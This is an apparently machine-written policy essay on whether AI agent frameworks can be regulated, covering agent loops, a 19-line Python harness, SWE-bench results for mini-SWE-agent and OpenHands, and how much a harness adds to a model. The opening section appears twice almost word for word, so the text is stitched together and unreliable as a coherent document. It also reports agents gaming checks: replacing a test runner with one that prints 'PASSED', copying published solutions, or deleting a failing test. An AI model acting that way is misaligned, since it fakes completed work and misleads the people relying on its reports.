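# Whether AI agent frameworks are too simple to regulate

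## What an agent loop is, and the argument that it cannot be regulated

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Agents write and repair code, answer customers, search the web and manage calendars, and lawmakers have begun to ask which part of such a product a rule should apply to. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer on AI legislation, counts more than 1,200 AI bills that US state lawmakers introduced in 2025, and sorts laws partly by the actor they target. A control point is a place in the chain from model to use where a rule can apply to someone able to comply with it. The obvious candidates for agents are the model, the published software that turns a model into an agent, and the particular agent somebody is running. One argument is that regulating the published software is hopeless because there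 is so little of it.

### An agent that repairs a failing test

Suppose a developer at an online shop changes some code, and an automated test of discount prices now fails. She asks a coding agent to get the test passing. The agent consists of a model and a harness. The model is a trained neural network that reads and produces text but cannot open a file or run a program. The harness is all the software around the model that turns its output into actions.

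The harness sends the model her request, some standing instructions and a list of tools, such as one that runs commands and one that edits files. The model's reply contains a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to run a command or use a service, in this case to run the tests. The harness runs them and sends back the error message. The model's next tool call is to read the file that calculates discounts, and the harness returns the file. The model then outputs a call to change one line, and the harness makes the change. After another call, the harness runs the tests again, and they pass. The model replies with a plain message and no tool call, so the harness stops.

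*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for Australia's industry department, describes the agent loop as a repeated cycle of planning, acting and observing. Under its definition, a system without this loop is not an agent. Hugo Bowne-Anderson, who writes for and teaches AI engineers, uses the field's shorthand, describing agents as language models "with tools in a loop".

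The harness also settles matters the developer may never notice. The model might ask to delete the test, which would end the failure too. A harness can carry out that request, refuse it, or stop and ask her. It can rerun the tests itself instead of accepting the model's statement that they pass. For de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, at least one control of this kind, working independently of the model's obedience, is a condition of being a harness at all, along with the loop, the tools and some management of what the model gets to read. By that test a bare loop that executes every request is only a demo. The wider usage, which counts any software that closes the loop, suits a discussion of regulation better, since a bare loop can delete files perfectly well. (Some sources say "scaffold" for the harness; Reid and colleagues keep that word for the extra tools and modules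 around it.)

A framework is a harness, or a kit for building one, published for others to install or build on. A well-known example is OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people message through WhatsApp or Slack. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven harnesses, uses "framework" only for the kits, but it also reports that the distinction is fading because makers of each now offer both. Whether a harness has been published is a more useful distinction for someone drafting a rule, because publication lets one group's choices reach many users.

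Many of those choices are defaults, settings that apply unless the user changes them. Others come later from plug-ins, which give an agent new instructions or tools. OpenClaw calls its plug-ins "skills". If the licence allows it, anyone can also start a fork, an independently maintained copy that may drop features of the original.

A deployment is a particular agent in use, with its operator, purpose, data and permissions. The developer's agent is one deployment, with access to the shop's code and perhaps to any passwords stored on her laptop. If a clinic used the same framework to sort letters from patients, that would be another deployment, with quite different risks.

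| Part | In the example | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Proposes the commands and the edit | The company that runs it on its servers, or whoever has downloaded it |
| Framework | The coding agent as published | Its maintainers, who choose the code and defaults of each release |
| Installed harness | The copy on her laptop | The developer or her employer, within what the software and its licence allow |
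| Plug-ins | An add-on for the shop's database, say | Their authors, and the marketplace that offers them |
| Deployment | The agent at work on the shop's code | The shop |

The model and the harness often run on separate machines. The programmer Pavel Panchekha, in *Agent Harnesses are Just Shells*, describes a coding agent whose model runs on the provider's servers while the harness runs on his own machine. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it without the developer's involvement, both can run on the user's machine, and the model's developer has no further control over it. The model and the framework can also come from unrelated makers. FitzGerald (2026), in *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated*, points out that OpenClaw's users can switch between Claude, ChatGPT and the open-source DeepSeek with a one-line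 command.

Safeguards are also split between the framework and the deployer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists what several frameworks supply and what the deployer still has to add. LangGraph, a kit for building agents, can pause a run before or after a given step, but the deployer must work out who has authority to approve what. Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK comes with a permission model, but the deployer must build a record of where data came from. So no single party decides how an agent behaves, even when each of its parts has a clear owner.

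### The four premises

The case against framework rules can be set out like this:

1. A working harness is short.
2. Anyone who wants one can rebuild it.
3. A rule on something anyone can rebuild does not bind the people it is meant for.
4. Models are costly to make and deployments have identifiable operators, so rules can bind there.

The conclusion is that rules on agent frameworks are futile, and that governance must target models or deployments instead.

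Engineers often say things close to premise 1. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Justin Hendrix (2026), in *Why the AI Policy Debate Should Focus More on the Harness*, that an agentic framework is "nothing more in some ways than a loop around the model". The smallest harness that Barbaste and colleagues examined, mini-SWE-agent, has roughly a hundred lines of code. Its only safety controls are limits on cost and on the number of steps. They write that the large harnesses mainly add safety, error recovery, cost management and room for extension. Premise 1 therefore looks sound for a harness that works. It applies much less to a harness that the shop would want to use with its customer database, and the parts mini-SWE-agent lacks are largely the ones a regulator would care about.

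Premise 2 does not follow from shortness alone, because people also need to be able to see the design and get the parts. The design of the agent loop is public, and its one scarce part, the model, can be rented. Barbaste and colleagues found that none of the harnesses they studied runs on a general-purpose kit such as LangChain; the teams behind them wrote their own loops. These are mostly professional teams, so the finding does not show that "anyone" can do it. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) comes a little closer to showing that. It compared seven harnesses on one software task, and two of them were open source, free to modify and "small enough to read in an afternoon". On that task the two cost between five and twenty-eight times less than the five widely used harnesses, and failed less often. One task is thin evidence, but it suggests that people may leave the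 big frameworks simply to save money, not to escape a rule.

Premise 3 is about people's conduct rather than software. The shop's developer could probably write her own loop, but I would not expect most people in her position to write one just to get rid of one confirmation prompt.

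## What an agent loop is, and the argument that it cannot be regulated

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Agents write and repair code, answer customers, search the web and manage calendars, and lawmakers have begun to ask where in such products rules should apply. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer on AI legislation from the Institute for Law & AI, counts more than 1,200 AI bills that US state lawmakers introduced in 2025, and sorts laws partly by the actor they target. A control point is a place in the chain from model to use where a rule can apply to someone able to comply with it. The three obvious candidates for agents are the model, the published software that turns a model into an agent, and the particular agent somebody is running. One argument is that regulating the published software is hopeless because there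 is so little of it.

### An agent that repairs a failing test

Suppose a developer at an online shop changes some code, and an automated test of discount prices now fails. She asks a coding agent to get the test passing. The agent has two main parts, a model and a harness. The model is a trained neural network that reads and produces text but cannot open a file or run a program. The harness is the software around the model that turns its output into actions.

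The harness sends the model her request, standing instructions and a list of tools, such as one that runs commands and one that edits files. The model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to run a command or use a service. The first call is to run the tests, and the harness runs them and sends back the error message. The second is to read the file that calculates discounts, and the harness returns it. The third is to change one line, and the harness makes the change. The fourth is to run the tests again, and this time they pass. The model then replies with a plain message and no tool call, and the harness stops.

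*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for Australia's industry department, describes the agent loop as a repeating cycle of planning, acting and observing. It does not count a system without this loop as an AI agent. Hugo Bowne-Anderson, who teaches engineers to build agents, uses the field's shorthand and defines them as language models "with tools in a loop".

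The harness also settles matters the developer may never notice. The model might ask to delete the test, which would end the failure too. A harness can carry out that request, refuse it, or stop and ask her. It can rerun the tests itself instead of accepting the model's statement that they pass. For de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, at least one control of this kind, independent of the model's obedience, is a condition of being a harness at all, along with the loop, the tools and some management of what the model gets to read. By that test a bare loop that executes every request is only a demo. The wider usage, which counts any software that closes the loop, suits a discussion of regulation better, since a bare loop can delete files perfectly well. (Some sources say "scaffold" for the harness; Reid and colleagues keep that word for the extra tools and modules.)

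A framework is a harness, or a kit for building one, that somebody has published for others to install or build on. A well-known example is OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people message through WhatsApp or Slack. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven harnesses, uses "framework" only for the kits. But it also reports that this distinction is blurring, because kit makers now ship finished harnesses and harness makers now offer theirs as kits. For someone drafting a rule, it is more useful to distinguish between what has been published and what hasn't, because publishing spreads one group's choices to many users.

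Many of those choices are default settings, which apply unless the user changes them. Others come later from plug-ins, which give an agent new instructions or tools. OpenClaw calls these plug-ins "skills". If the licence allows it, anyone can also start a fork, an independently maintained copy that may drop features of the original.

A deployment is a particular agent in use, with its operator, purpose, data and permissions. The developer's agent is one deployment, with access to the shop's code and perhaps to any unprotected passwords on her laptop. An agent built on the same framework to sort letters from patients at a clinic would be another, with quite different risks.

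| Part | In the example | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Proposes the commands and the edit | The company that runs it on its servers, or whoever has downloaded it |
| Framework | The coding agent as published | Its maintainers, who choose the code and defaults of each release |
| Installed harness | The copy on her laptop | The developer or her employer, within what the software and its licence allow |
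| Plug-ins | An add-on for the shop's database, say | Their authors, and the marketplace that offers them |
| Deployment | The agent at work on the shop's code | The shop |

The model and the harness often run on different machines. In *Agent Harnesses are Just Shells*, the programmer Pavel Panchekha describes a coding agent whose model runs on the provider's servers while the harness runs on his own machine. Users can run both themselves if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it without the developer's involvement. The model and the framework can also come from unrelated makers. FitzGerald (2026) points out in *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* that OpenClaw's users can switch between Claude, ChatGPT and the open-source DeepSeek with a one-line command.

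Safeguards don't divide neatly between framework and deployer either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists what several frameworks supply and what the deployer still has to add. LangGraph, a kit for building agents, can pause a run before or after a given step, but the deployer must decide who has authority over what. Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK includes a permission model but leaves the deployer to build a record of where data came from. So even when every part of an agent has a clear owner, no single owner decides how the agent behaves.

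### The four premises

The case against framework rules runs like this:

1. A working harness is short.
2. Anyone who wants one can rebuild it.
3. A rule on something anyone can rebuild does not bind the people it is meant for.
4. Models are costly to make and deployments have identifiable operators, so rules can bind there.

The conclusion is that rules on agent frameworks are futile, and that governance must target models or deployments instead.

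Engineers often say things close to premise 1. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Justin Hendrix (2026), in *Why the AI Policy Debate Should Focus More on the Harness*, that an agentic framework is "nothing more in some ways than a loop around the model". The smallest harness that Barbaste and colleagues examined, mini-SWE-agent, has roughly a hundred lines, and its only safety controls are limits on cost and steps. The large harnesses mostly add safety, error recovery, cost management and room for extension. Premise 1 therefore looks sound for a harness that works. It tells us much less about a harness that the shop would trust with access to its customer database, and the parts missing from the small harness are largely the ones a regulator would care about.

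Premise 2 does not follow from shortness alone, because people also need to know the loop's design and have access to a model. The design is public, and the model, the only scarce component, can be rented. Barbaste and colleagues found that none of the eleven harnesses they studied runs on a general-purpose kit such as LangChain; the field uses hand-written loops. But many of these come from professional teams, so the finding does not show that anyone could write one. Panchekha guesses that one person could build a fairly full harness, with permissions and control over running programs, in a few months.

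People may also have reasons unrelated to the law to use a small harness. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared seven harnesses on one software task. Two were open source, free to modify and "small enough to read in an afternoon". They cost between five and twenty-eight times less than the five widely used ones and failed less often. The evidence is thin because it comes from a single task, but the saving is large. Changing somebody else's harness is quicker still. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, say that reconfiguring one into an agent that behaves differently can take only hours, and that forks multiply beyond what any licensing or certification scheme could track.

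Premise 3 differs from the others because it concerns people's conduct. The shop's developer could probably write her own loop, but it is less clear that she would do so just to remove one confirmation prompt. A person running a fraud very likely would. Either might be among "the people it is meant for", but the premise is much more plausible for the fraudster.

Premise 4 has a precedent in European law. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the EU AI Act splits duties among model providers, system providers and the deployers who use the systems. A company that trains a large model is easy to find, and so is a shop that runs an agent. But the policy analysts Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), call the model a "decidedly suboptimal regulatory target" because capabilities and risks increasingly come from the surrounding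 software and computing power as well. They add that rules on use can burden people as heavily as rules on models, and often more heavily.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If a harness took a large team several years to build, few organisations could build one, and a regulator could find them all. If it were short but some secret part kept others from copying it, whoever held the secret would be the obvious target for regulation. If people could rebuild it but rarely did, a rule on the published version would still change what most agents do. And if models and deployments were as hard to regulate as frameworks, the argument would show that framework rules fail, but not that any other rule would work better.

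Hu and Rong are an example of that last possibility. They agree that harnesses are too easy to alter and copy for licensing to keep up. But they also describe agents that run on open-weight models and on hardware that no single party controls, sometimes with no operator a court could name. They therefore recommend building limits into the technical protocols agents depend on, rather than regulating models or deployments.

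Engineers such as Krikorian and Panchekha come closest to making this argument. No policy writer appears to have stated all four premises together, so this report reconstructs the argument from remarks like theirs and from laws that address only models and systems. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the related argument that the ability to develop AI spreads quickly to small actors whom the state can hardly see, so governance should concentrate on the most advanced systems. But it covers AI development in general and draws no conclusion about agent frameworks.

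The fact that the laws don't mention agent frameworks is weak evidence that frameworks cannot be regulated. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and Gardhouse and colleagues stress that it predates the wide use of AI agents. Lawmakers who had not encountered agent frameworks cannot have judged them impossible to regulate. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, so a harness can fall within its scope as part of a system even though the Act does not single it out.

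### Three things a framework rule could do

The phrase "regulating a framework" is vague, which gives the argument some of its force. A law could restrict publication by banning the release of certain frameworks or requiring a licence to release them. It could leave publication unrestricted but require certain features or defaults. Or it could place duties on those who distribute frameworks and plug-ins, such as marketplaces and code-hosting sites.

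A restriction on publishing agent loops works only if it keeps them scarce. If a developer can write a loop herself, or find a copy that somebody saved before the ban, the restriction only inconveniences her. One surviving copy can supply everyone who knows where to find it, so premise 3 is nearly as strong an objection to this kind of restriction as its supporters expect.

Required defaults affect people who install a program and leave its settings alone. According to *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), OpenClaw inherits the privileges of the account that installs it. It can read any file that user can read, unless the user turns on sandboxing, which confines the agent to a closed-off part of the machine. IMDA asks users to tighten these settings themselves. A rule could instead require the maintainers to ship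 the program with the sandbox on. Someone who writes a private loop would escape the rule, but the sandbox would stay on for everyone who installs OpenClaw and keeps the default.

It would also cover decisions that current law tends to miss. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a study of how legal definitions fit agents, argues that engineering choices about tool access, data permissions and loop design determine how risky an agent is in practice, and that existing legal frameworks don't cover them.

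Duties on distributors also remain useful because someone who rebuilds the loop has not rebuilt the supply of plug-ins. IMDA reports that by February 2026 security researchers had flagged more than 800 malicious skills, as OpenClaw's plug-ins are called, on the public marketplace ClawHub. The American Enterprise Institute's *Web 4.0 and the Accountability Vacuum* proposes making such marketplaces accountable, possibly by requiring reports and setting conditions under which they become liable. Nine of the eleven harnesses in Barbaste and colleagues' study read skills in the same file format. A home-made harness that reads this format could use the same marketplace, and its owner would benefit from any checks the marketplace had to run, although someone determined to avoid those checks could get the files elsewhere.

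Premise 3 is therefore a nearly decisive objection to restricting publication, but for rules on defaults and distributors' duties it mainly limits how many people are covered. That limit matters a great deal if the aim is to stop a capable criminal, who can avoid all three kinds of rule, and far less if the concern is the shop's developer, who never meant to give an agent full access to her laptop.

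The main opposing view is that the harness should be governed in its own right, as Jia'an Liu argues in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, written for the United Nations University. Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, likewise want oversight to shift toward the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents and the systems they act on. Krikorian calls a framework little more than a loop, but he also wants policy to address the harness together with the model. They can all accept that a harness can be short, and grant premises 1 and 2 in full, but still dispute premise 3, because permissions and approval steps can protect a framework's users even if someone else can write another framework.

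## Rebuilding a working agent in a few hundred lines

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about programming, and the most direct test is to write an agent and see how much code it takes. *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, by Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, presents one of about 60 lines. The listing below follows their design but shortens it further, for instance by keeping one running text instead of a list of messages labelled by sender. It is written in Python, and anything after a # sign is a comment that the computer ignores. The agent's only tool is the shell, the program that runs typed commands on a computer.

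```python
import subprocess
from openai import OpenAI

client = OpenAI()                        # connects to a rented model
RULES = """You repair code in the current folder. To run a shell
command, end your reply with RUN: followed by the command.
When the task is finished, reply without RUN:."""
log = "Task: the discount test fails. Get it to pass.\n"

for step in range(20):                   # step limit: at most 20 calls
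    reply = client.responses.create(     # send the rules and the whole log
        model="MODEL-NAME", instructions=RULES, input=log).output_text
    log += reply + "\n"                  # record what the model wrote
    before, marker, command = reply.partition("RUN:")
    if not marker:                       # stop condition: no command
        break
    result = subprocess.run(             # the one tool: run the command
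        command, shell=True, text=True, timeout=60,
        stdout=subprocess.PIPE, stderr=subprocess.STDOUT)
    log += "Output:\n" + result.stdout + "\n"   # the model reads this next

print(reply)
```

The code is nineteen lines long, not counting blank lines. To run it, the user must fill in the name of a model and have an account with the company that sells access to it. The loop stops after the twentieth call even if the task is unfinished. *CrossSWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks that span several code repositories, also limits each run, to 300 steps and $10 of model use.

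### Three turns on the failing test

Suppose the shop's developer starts this program in the folder that holds her code. The faulty function subtracts the discount percentage from the price as if it were an amount of money, so 20% off a price of 50 comes out as 30 instead of 40. A capable model might fix it like this:

| Turn | The harness sends | The model returns | The harness runs the command and records |
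|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The rules and the task | `RUN: pytest test_discounts.py` | The test fails: `assert 30 == 40` |
| 2 | All of that, plus the first reply and the error | `RUN: cat discounts.py` | The file, with the line `return price - percent` |
| 3 | All of that, plus the second reply and the file | `RUN: sed -i 's#price - percent#price * (1 - percent / 100)#' discounts.py && pytest test_discounts.py` | The test passes |

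Here `pytest` runs the test, `cat` prints a file and `sed` replaces one piece of text with another. On the fourth call, the model outputs a success message and no command, so the loop stops.

The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness sends the whole log every time. On a long job, sending the log gets expensive, and eventually the log exceeds the model's input limit. Larger harnesses contain code to shorten the log, but this one doesn't, so it would fail once the log passed that limit.

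The agent would also have run any command the developer's account allows, including one to delete the test. A prompt asking her to approve each command would be as short as the loop, adding about two lines. A maintainer could add it in a minute, and a user who found it annoying could delete it just as fast.

### What mini-SWE-agent achieved

Mini-SWE-agent, the smallest harness in Barbaste and colleagues' study, is better evidence of whether such a loop does useful work than a nineteen-line toy, which is little evidence either way. Lieret and others at Princeton and Stanford built it to the same plan as their tutorial. The agent itself is a hundred lines, and *mini-swe-agent*, an earlier description of the project, counts about 100 more for the connection to the model, the part that runs commands and the start-up script. The agent's only tool is bash, a common shell.

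The team tested mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults and feature requests from twelve open-source Python projects. The agent receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and its change must pass hidden tests. In July 2025 SWE-bench announced that the agent, a couple of hundred lines of code running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, had solved 65% of the tasks. This was close to Anthropic's own result, which the agent's makers put at 70%, with a harness that Anthropic had not published. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic's figure as 72.7%.

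The gap was even smaller with OpenHands, a much larger open-source harness with tools for editing files, browsing the web and running Python. With Claude Opus 4.5, OpenHands solved 77.6% of the tasks and mini-SWE-agent solved 76.8%, a difference of four tasks out of 500. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, reports the same score for mini-SWE-agent and welcomes it because it does not come from the AI companies themselves.

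| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands | Anthropic's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | not listed | 63.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 70.4% | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 77.6% | 80.9% |

The figures in the table come from Guo and colleagues, who warn against treating them as a controlled experiment. Some runs allowed the model more reasoning than others, and that alone can change a score by more than four tasks. With a medium reasoning setting, for example, mini-SWE-agent and Opus 4.5 reached only 74.4%. The figures do support the rougher claim that a very small harness could come within a few points of a very large one on this kind of work.

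Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) explain in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that SWE-bench Verified can no longer measure the best models, because scores have reached the ceiling and models may have seen the older problems in training. Vals AI, a testing company, has stopped running new models on the benchmark (*SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). Its last leader, Claude Opus 5, scored 97% in mini-SWE-agent, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96.4% at ten cents a task.

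The small harness has stayed in use longer than the benchmark, though. Dan and colleagues used it for several of the models they tested on the benchmark's successor, which they had repaired and made harder to cheat, and one of those models, Kimi K3, solved 97.5% of the tasks. On DeepSWE, where there is still plenty of room to improve, *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) reports 44.25% for one model in mini-SWE-agent and 46.90% for the same model in OpenHands. The model took more than twice as many steps in OpenHands. Benchmarks like these cover programming jobs with a clear test at the end. A personal assistant such as OpenClaw needs a good deal more code because it has to stay on, remember things and answer messages.

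### Why the 2024 version needed more code

The same research group had released a larger harness, SWE-agent, in 2024. It gave the model special tools and interfaces for working with code. Its makers attribute the difference in size to changes in the models. Developers had trained earlier models mainly to hold a conversation, so a harness had to make up for skills the models lacked. Since then, developers have trained models specifically to write code as agents, which means choosing a command, reading the error and trying something else. Models trained this way can find and edit files with ordinary shell commands. The makers write on the current project page, *mini-swe-agent*, that much of the older machinery is "not needed at all" for a useful agent.

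Engineers elsewhere have noticed the same thing. Bowne-Anderson calls it the "Kirby effect", a name borrowed from Nicolay Gerold, who works on the coding agent Amp. Gerold's idea is that every component of a harness is built on the assumption that the model cannot do something alone, so the component can be removed once a better model can do it. The makers of Manus, a general-purpose agent, rebuilt its architecture five times in a year.

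The benchmark scores only partly support this. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mini-SWE-agent scored about eleven percentage points below Anthropic's own harness, and with Claude Opus 4.5 it scored four points below. But a better model fails fewer tasks in any harness, which tends to shrink the gap in points. Mini-SWE-agent failed about 30% more tasks than Anthropic's harness with the older model and still failed about 21% more with the newer one. Its gap with OpenHands narrowed more, from nearly a fifth more failures with Sonnet 4 to 4% more with Opus 4.5. Not all earlier harnesses were large, either. For an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic deliberately used little more than a prompt, a bash tool and a tool for editing files.

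The Kirby effect applies to some parts of a harness more than others. A tool that helps a weak model edit files becomes pointless once the model edits files well. A permission check is still needed, because no matter how good a model is at programming, it cannot tell from the code whether the shop wants an agent in its customer database. Bowne-Anderson lists guardrails and handing over to a human among the parts that will last. Better models therefore strengthen premise 1 for the parts that get work done, but barely affect it for safeguards.

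### Who actually writes their own loop

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives mixed evidence on whether organisations build their own agents in practice. It draws on interviews and an online survey conducted between April and November 2025. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 17 had built their agents in-house and called the model directly, and three used an outside framework. In the survey, however, 61% of the deployed agents used frameworks, most often LangChain or its companion LangGraph.

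These numbers describe different groups. The interviewers started with teams they knew at large technology companies that do a lot of AI research, then expanded to other sectors and smaller firms. All 20 teams had an agent in production or a pilot, and they were the sort of teams that can spare engineers to write and maintain a loop. The survey went out through a summit, a meetup and an online course on agents, and on LinkedIn, Discord and X. It drew 306 valid responses, of which 86 described a system in production or a pilot. People who take a course on building agents may well be more likely than a big company's engineers to start from a published framework.

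The interviewers could also ask how a whole system fitted together, whereas a survey respondent who ticked "framework" may have meant the entire agent or one component. Respondents could also skip any question. Pan and colleagues say that their results do not estimate how common each practice is, so neither 85% nor 61% can stand for the share of all agents that a framework rule would miss or reach. The safest reading is that building in-house was normal among well-staffed teams in 2025, while published frameworks were still widely used.

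The teams' reasons are more useful for premise 2 than the percentages. Some needed to connect the agent to company systems that no framework supported well. Others found the loop easy enough to write and did not want to add a lot of outside code. A few had company policies that forbid certain external libraries. Two had started with a framework such as CrewAI and moved off it for production. Their decisions confirm that a competent team can do without a framework, and none of these reasons involves avoiding regulation.

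These teams also restricted their agents. Some gave the agent read-only access, and some checked its work in a sandbox before it reached a live system. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. An organisation that builds its own loop can set strict limits, but it has to choose them itself.

### What a line count leaves out

Willison puts mini-SWE-agent at about 9,000 lines of Python, some 45 times the advertised total. The larger figure most likely covers the entire project, which includes a viewer for past runs, a tool for running many tasks at once and support for several kinds of sandbox. The smaller figure covers only one basic path through the code. Both counts are fair, and someone who wants only the loop can ignore most of the 9,000 lines.

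Some of the agent's behaviour is set in configuration files rather than in the Python code. *ProgramBench* (2026), which tests whether models can write whole programs from scratch, uses these files to set limits for mini-SWE-agent. They cut off any command after three minutes, shorten long output, and warn the model to finish up when fewer than 20 steps or ten minutes remain. A rule on defaults would cover settings like these, which a count of program lines leaves out.

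The agent also depends on code that other people wrote. The nineteen-line listing imports OpenAI's library to reach the model. According to LiteLLM's *mini-swe-agent* page, the real agent relies on LiteLLM, a library that translates between the formats of different model providers. The operating system supplies the shell and the commands for searching and editing. mini-SWE-agent can also run commands inside containers, which are closed-off environments with their own files. Switching from running commands directly to running them in a container takes only a tiny change, but separate software such as Docker, which is vastly bigger than the agent, does all the work of isolating them.

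The largest omission is the model. Vals AI ran every model in its main comparison in the same small harness, and the scores ranged from 7.8% for Command A to 97% for Claude Opus 5. So whether a hundred lines make "a working harness" (premise 1) depends heavily on which model they call. The interviewed teams had not rebuilt the model. Seventeen of the 20 used closed models from outside providers, even though most of them wrote their own loops.

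These hidden parts don't make an agent hard to rebuild. The libraries, the shell and the container software are free to download, and anyone with a payment card can rent a model. SWE-bench (2025) estimated that repeating its benchmark run with the small model GPT-5-mini would cost $18. The loop can be so short because other people have already built most of what the agent needs.

Experience with failures is harder to download than code. The tutorial by Lieret and colleagues goes on to list repairs that a beginner would discover only by getting stuck. A model may open a text editor that waits for a human to type, so the harness needs a time limit and has to report the problem to the model. The nineteen-line version has a time limit, but reaching it crashes the whole program. A model may also format its command incorrectly, in which case the harness should restate the required format. The nineteen-line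 version would instead treat the badly formatted command as the end of the job. Each repair takes only a few lines once somebody has identified the problem.

Some failures are much harder to notice because the run appears to succeed. While repairing their benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that an agent could pass without fixing anything if it replaced the program that runs the tests with one that prints "PASSED". In an earlier round, with the internet open, a model had copied published solutions word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked GitHub, which hosts the code, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks. To address this, they cut the agent off from the network and reran the tests on a copy of the project that the agent had never touched. The shop's developer has a smaller version of the same problem, because her harness prints that the test passes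 but she has no independent check that the agent left the test alone.

So premise 2 holds for a loop that usually works but is much weaker for one that people can rely on. Published code narrows the difference because a newcomer can copy the fixes along with the loop, though the newcomer has to know that the fixes matter.

### Whether coding agents make rebuilding cheaper

Premise 2 originally concerned people who can program, but coding agents may extend it to people who can't. The best models now complete nearly all the repairs in SWE-bench, which often require finding one fault in a large unfamiliar project. Writing a 60-line loop is a far smaller job. Bowne-Anderson gives 131 lines for a simple coding agent and 61 for a search agent. Bowne-Anderson adds that a coding agent can read its own tool definitions, write a new tool, load it and use it at the next step. Live-SWE-agent uses this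 as its method, starting a task with a limited set of tools, such as bash commands, and writing more as it works.

Any rule meant to keep harnesses scarce has a loophole, because someone with a compliant, guarded coding agent could ask it to write an unguarded one. The model's developer could train it to refuse, but the request looks like any other programming task, and thousands of students and engineers make it for ordinary reasons. A refusal broad enough to stop someone evading the rule would also obstruct everyone else.

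Even when an agent's code is easy to write, somebody still has to decide what the agent may touch and check that it works when the model or the surrounding software changes. Pan and colleagues describe teams that kept old models running because newer ones broke their agents. A coding agent can help with the repairs, but a person who has never heard of sandboxes is unlikely to ask for one, so the safeguards they get will depend largely on what the model adds unasked. If the model usually adds a confirmation prompt when it writes an agent loop, most loops made this way will have one, much as if it were a default setting in a published framework. The model's developer makes that choice, even though the harness has no maintainer.

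## Measuring how much a mature harness adds to the same model

A short loop can work and still perform much worse than a mature harness. If it does, people who leave a published framework get worse results, which would keep some of them under a rule they could otherwise escape. If the two perform about equally well, people stay mostly out of convenience and habit. A single benchmark score can't show which is true because it always measures a model and a harness together.

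### What the extra code is for

Mature harnesses use compaction to keep a long log within the model's input limit. The harness has the model summarise the older part of the log, then sends the summary and the latest turns. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) tested compaction by switching it off in a small harness they had built for medical records and paperwork. One set of tasks involves working through hospital and insurance websites, for instance to resolve a refused claim. Qwen3.6, an open-weight model, completed 44% of these tasks with compaction and about 5% without it, because the log overflowed in 67 of the 72 runs without compaction. But they had set a low input limit so that compaction would run. In the published harnesses they tested at the models' full limits, it ran in only 2% to 5% of runs.

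Special tools for searching and editing files spare the model from composing long shell commands, but a badly designed tool interface can do harm. Some harnesses save space by showing the model only a few tools and making it search for the rest. When Wang and colleagues tried this, the models found the right tool and then called it incorrectly. Qwen3.6 did so in 95 of 96 runs on one set of tasks. It reached the same score as before but used three times as many tokens, the units of text that models read and write and providers charge for.

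Besides rerunning tests, a harness can have the model review its own answer before accepting it, or can just check that an answer exists. ZeroClaw, one of the published harnesses in the medical study, checks that an answer exists, which raised Qwen3.6's score on questions about long patient histories from 42% to 51%.

Planning usually means a to-do list that the harness shows the model at every turn. Without the list, another open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, stopped after a median of 63 turns instead of 176 on the website tasks, and its success rate fell from 18% to roughly zero. Qwen3.6 did about equally well on those tasks with and without the list.

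Subagents are extra runs of the model, each with its own log, that take on part of a job, such as searching a large codebase. The main agent receives only their results, so its log stays short. Subagents can be expensive. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a case in which a single agent produced a broken computer game in 20 minutes for $9, while several agents running on the same model produced a working one in six hours for $200. Some of that improvement may come from the extra computing rather than the design, since a single agent with $200 to spend might also have done better.

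### Splitting a score between model and harness

To find out what a harness adds, researchers run the same model on the same tasks in different harnesses, with the same time limit, token allowance and grading. They need more than one model, because a harness may happen to suit one of them, and more than one run, because the same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. Each score then breaks down like this:

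score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + noise

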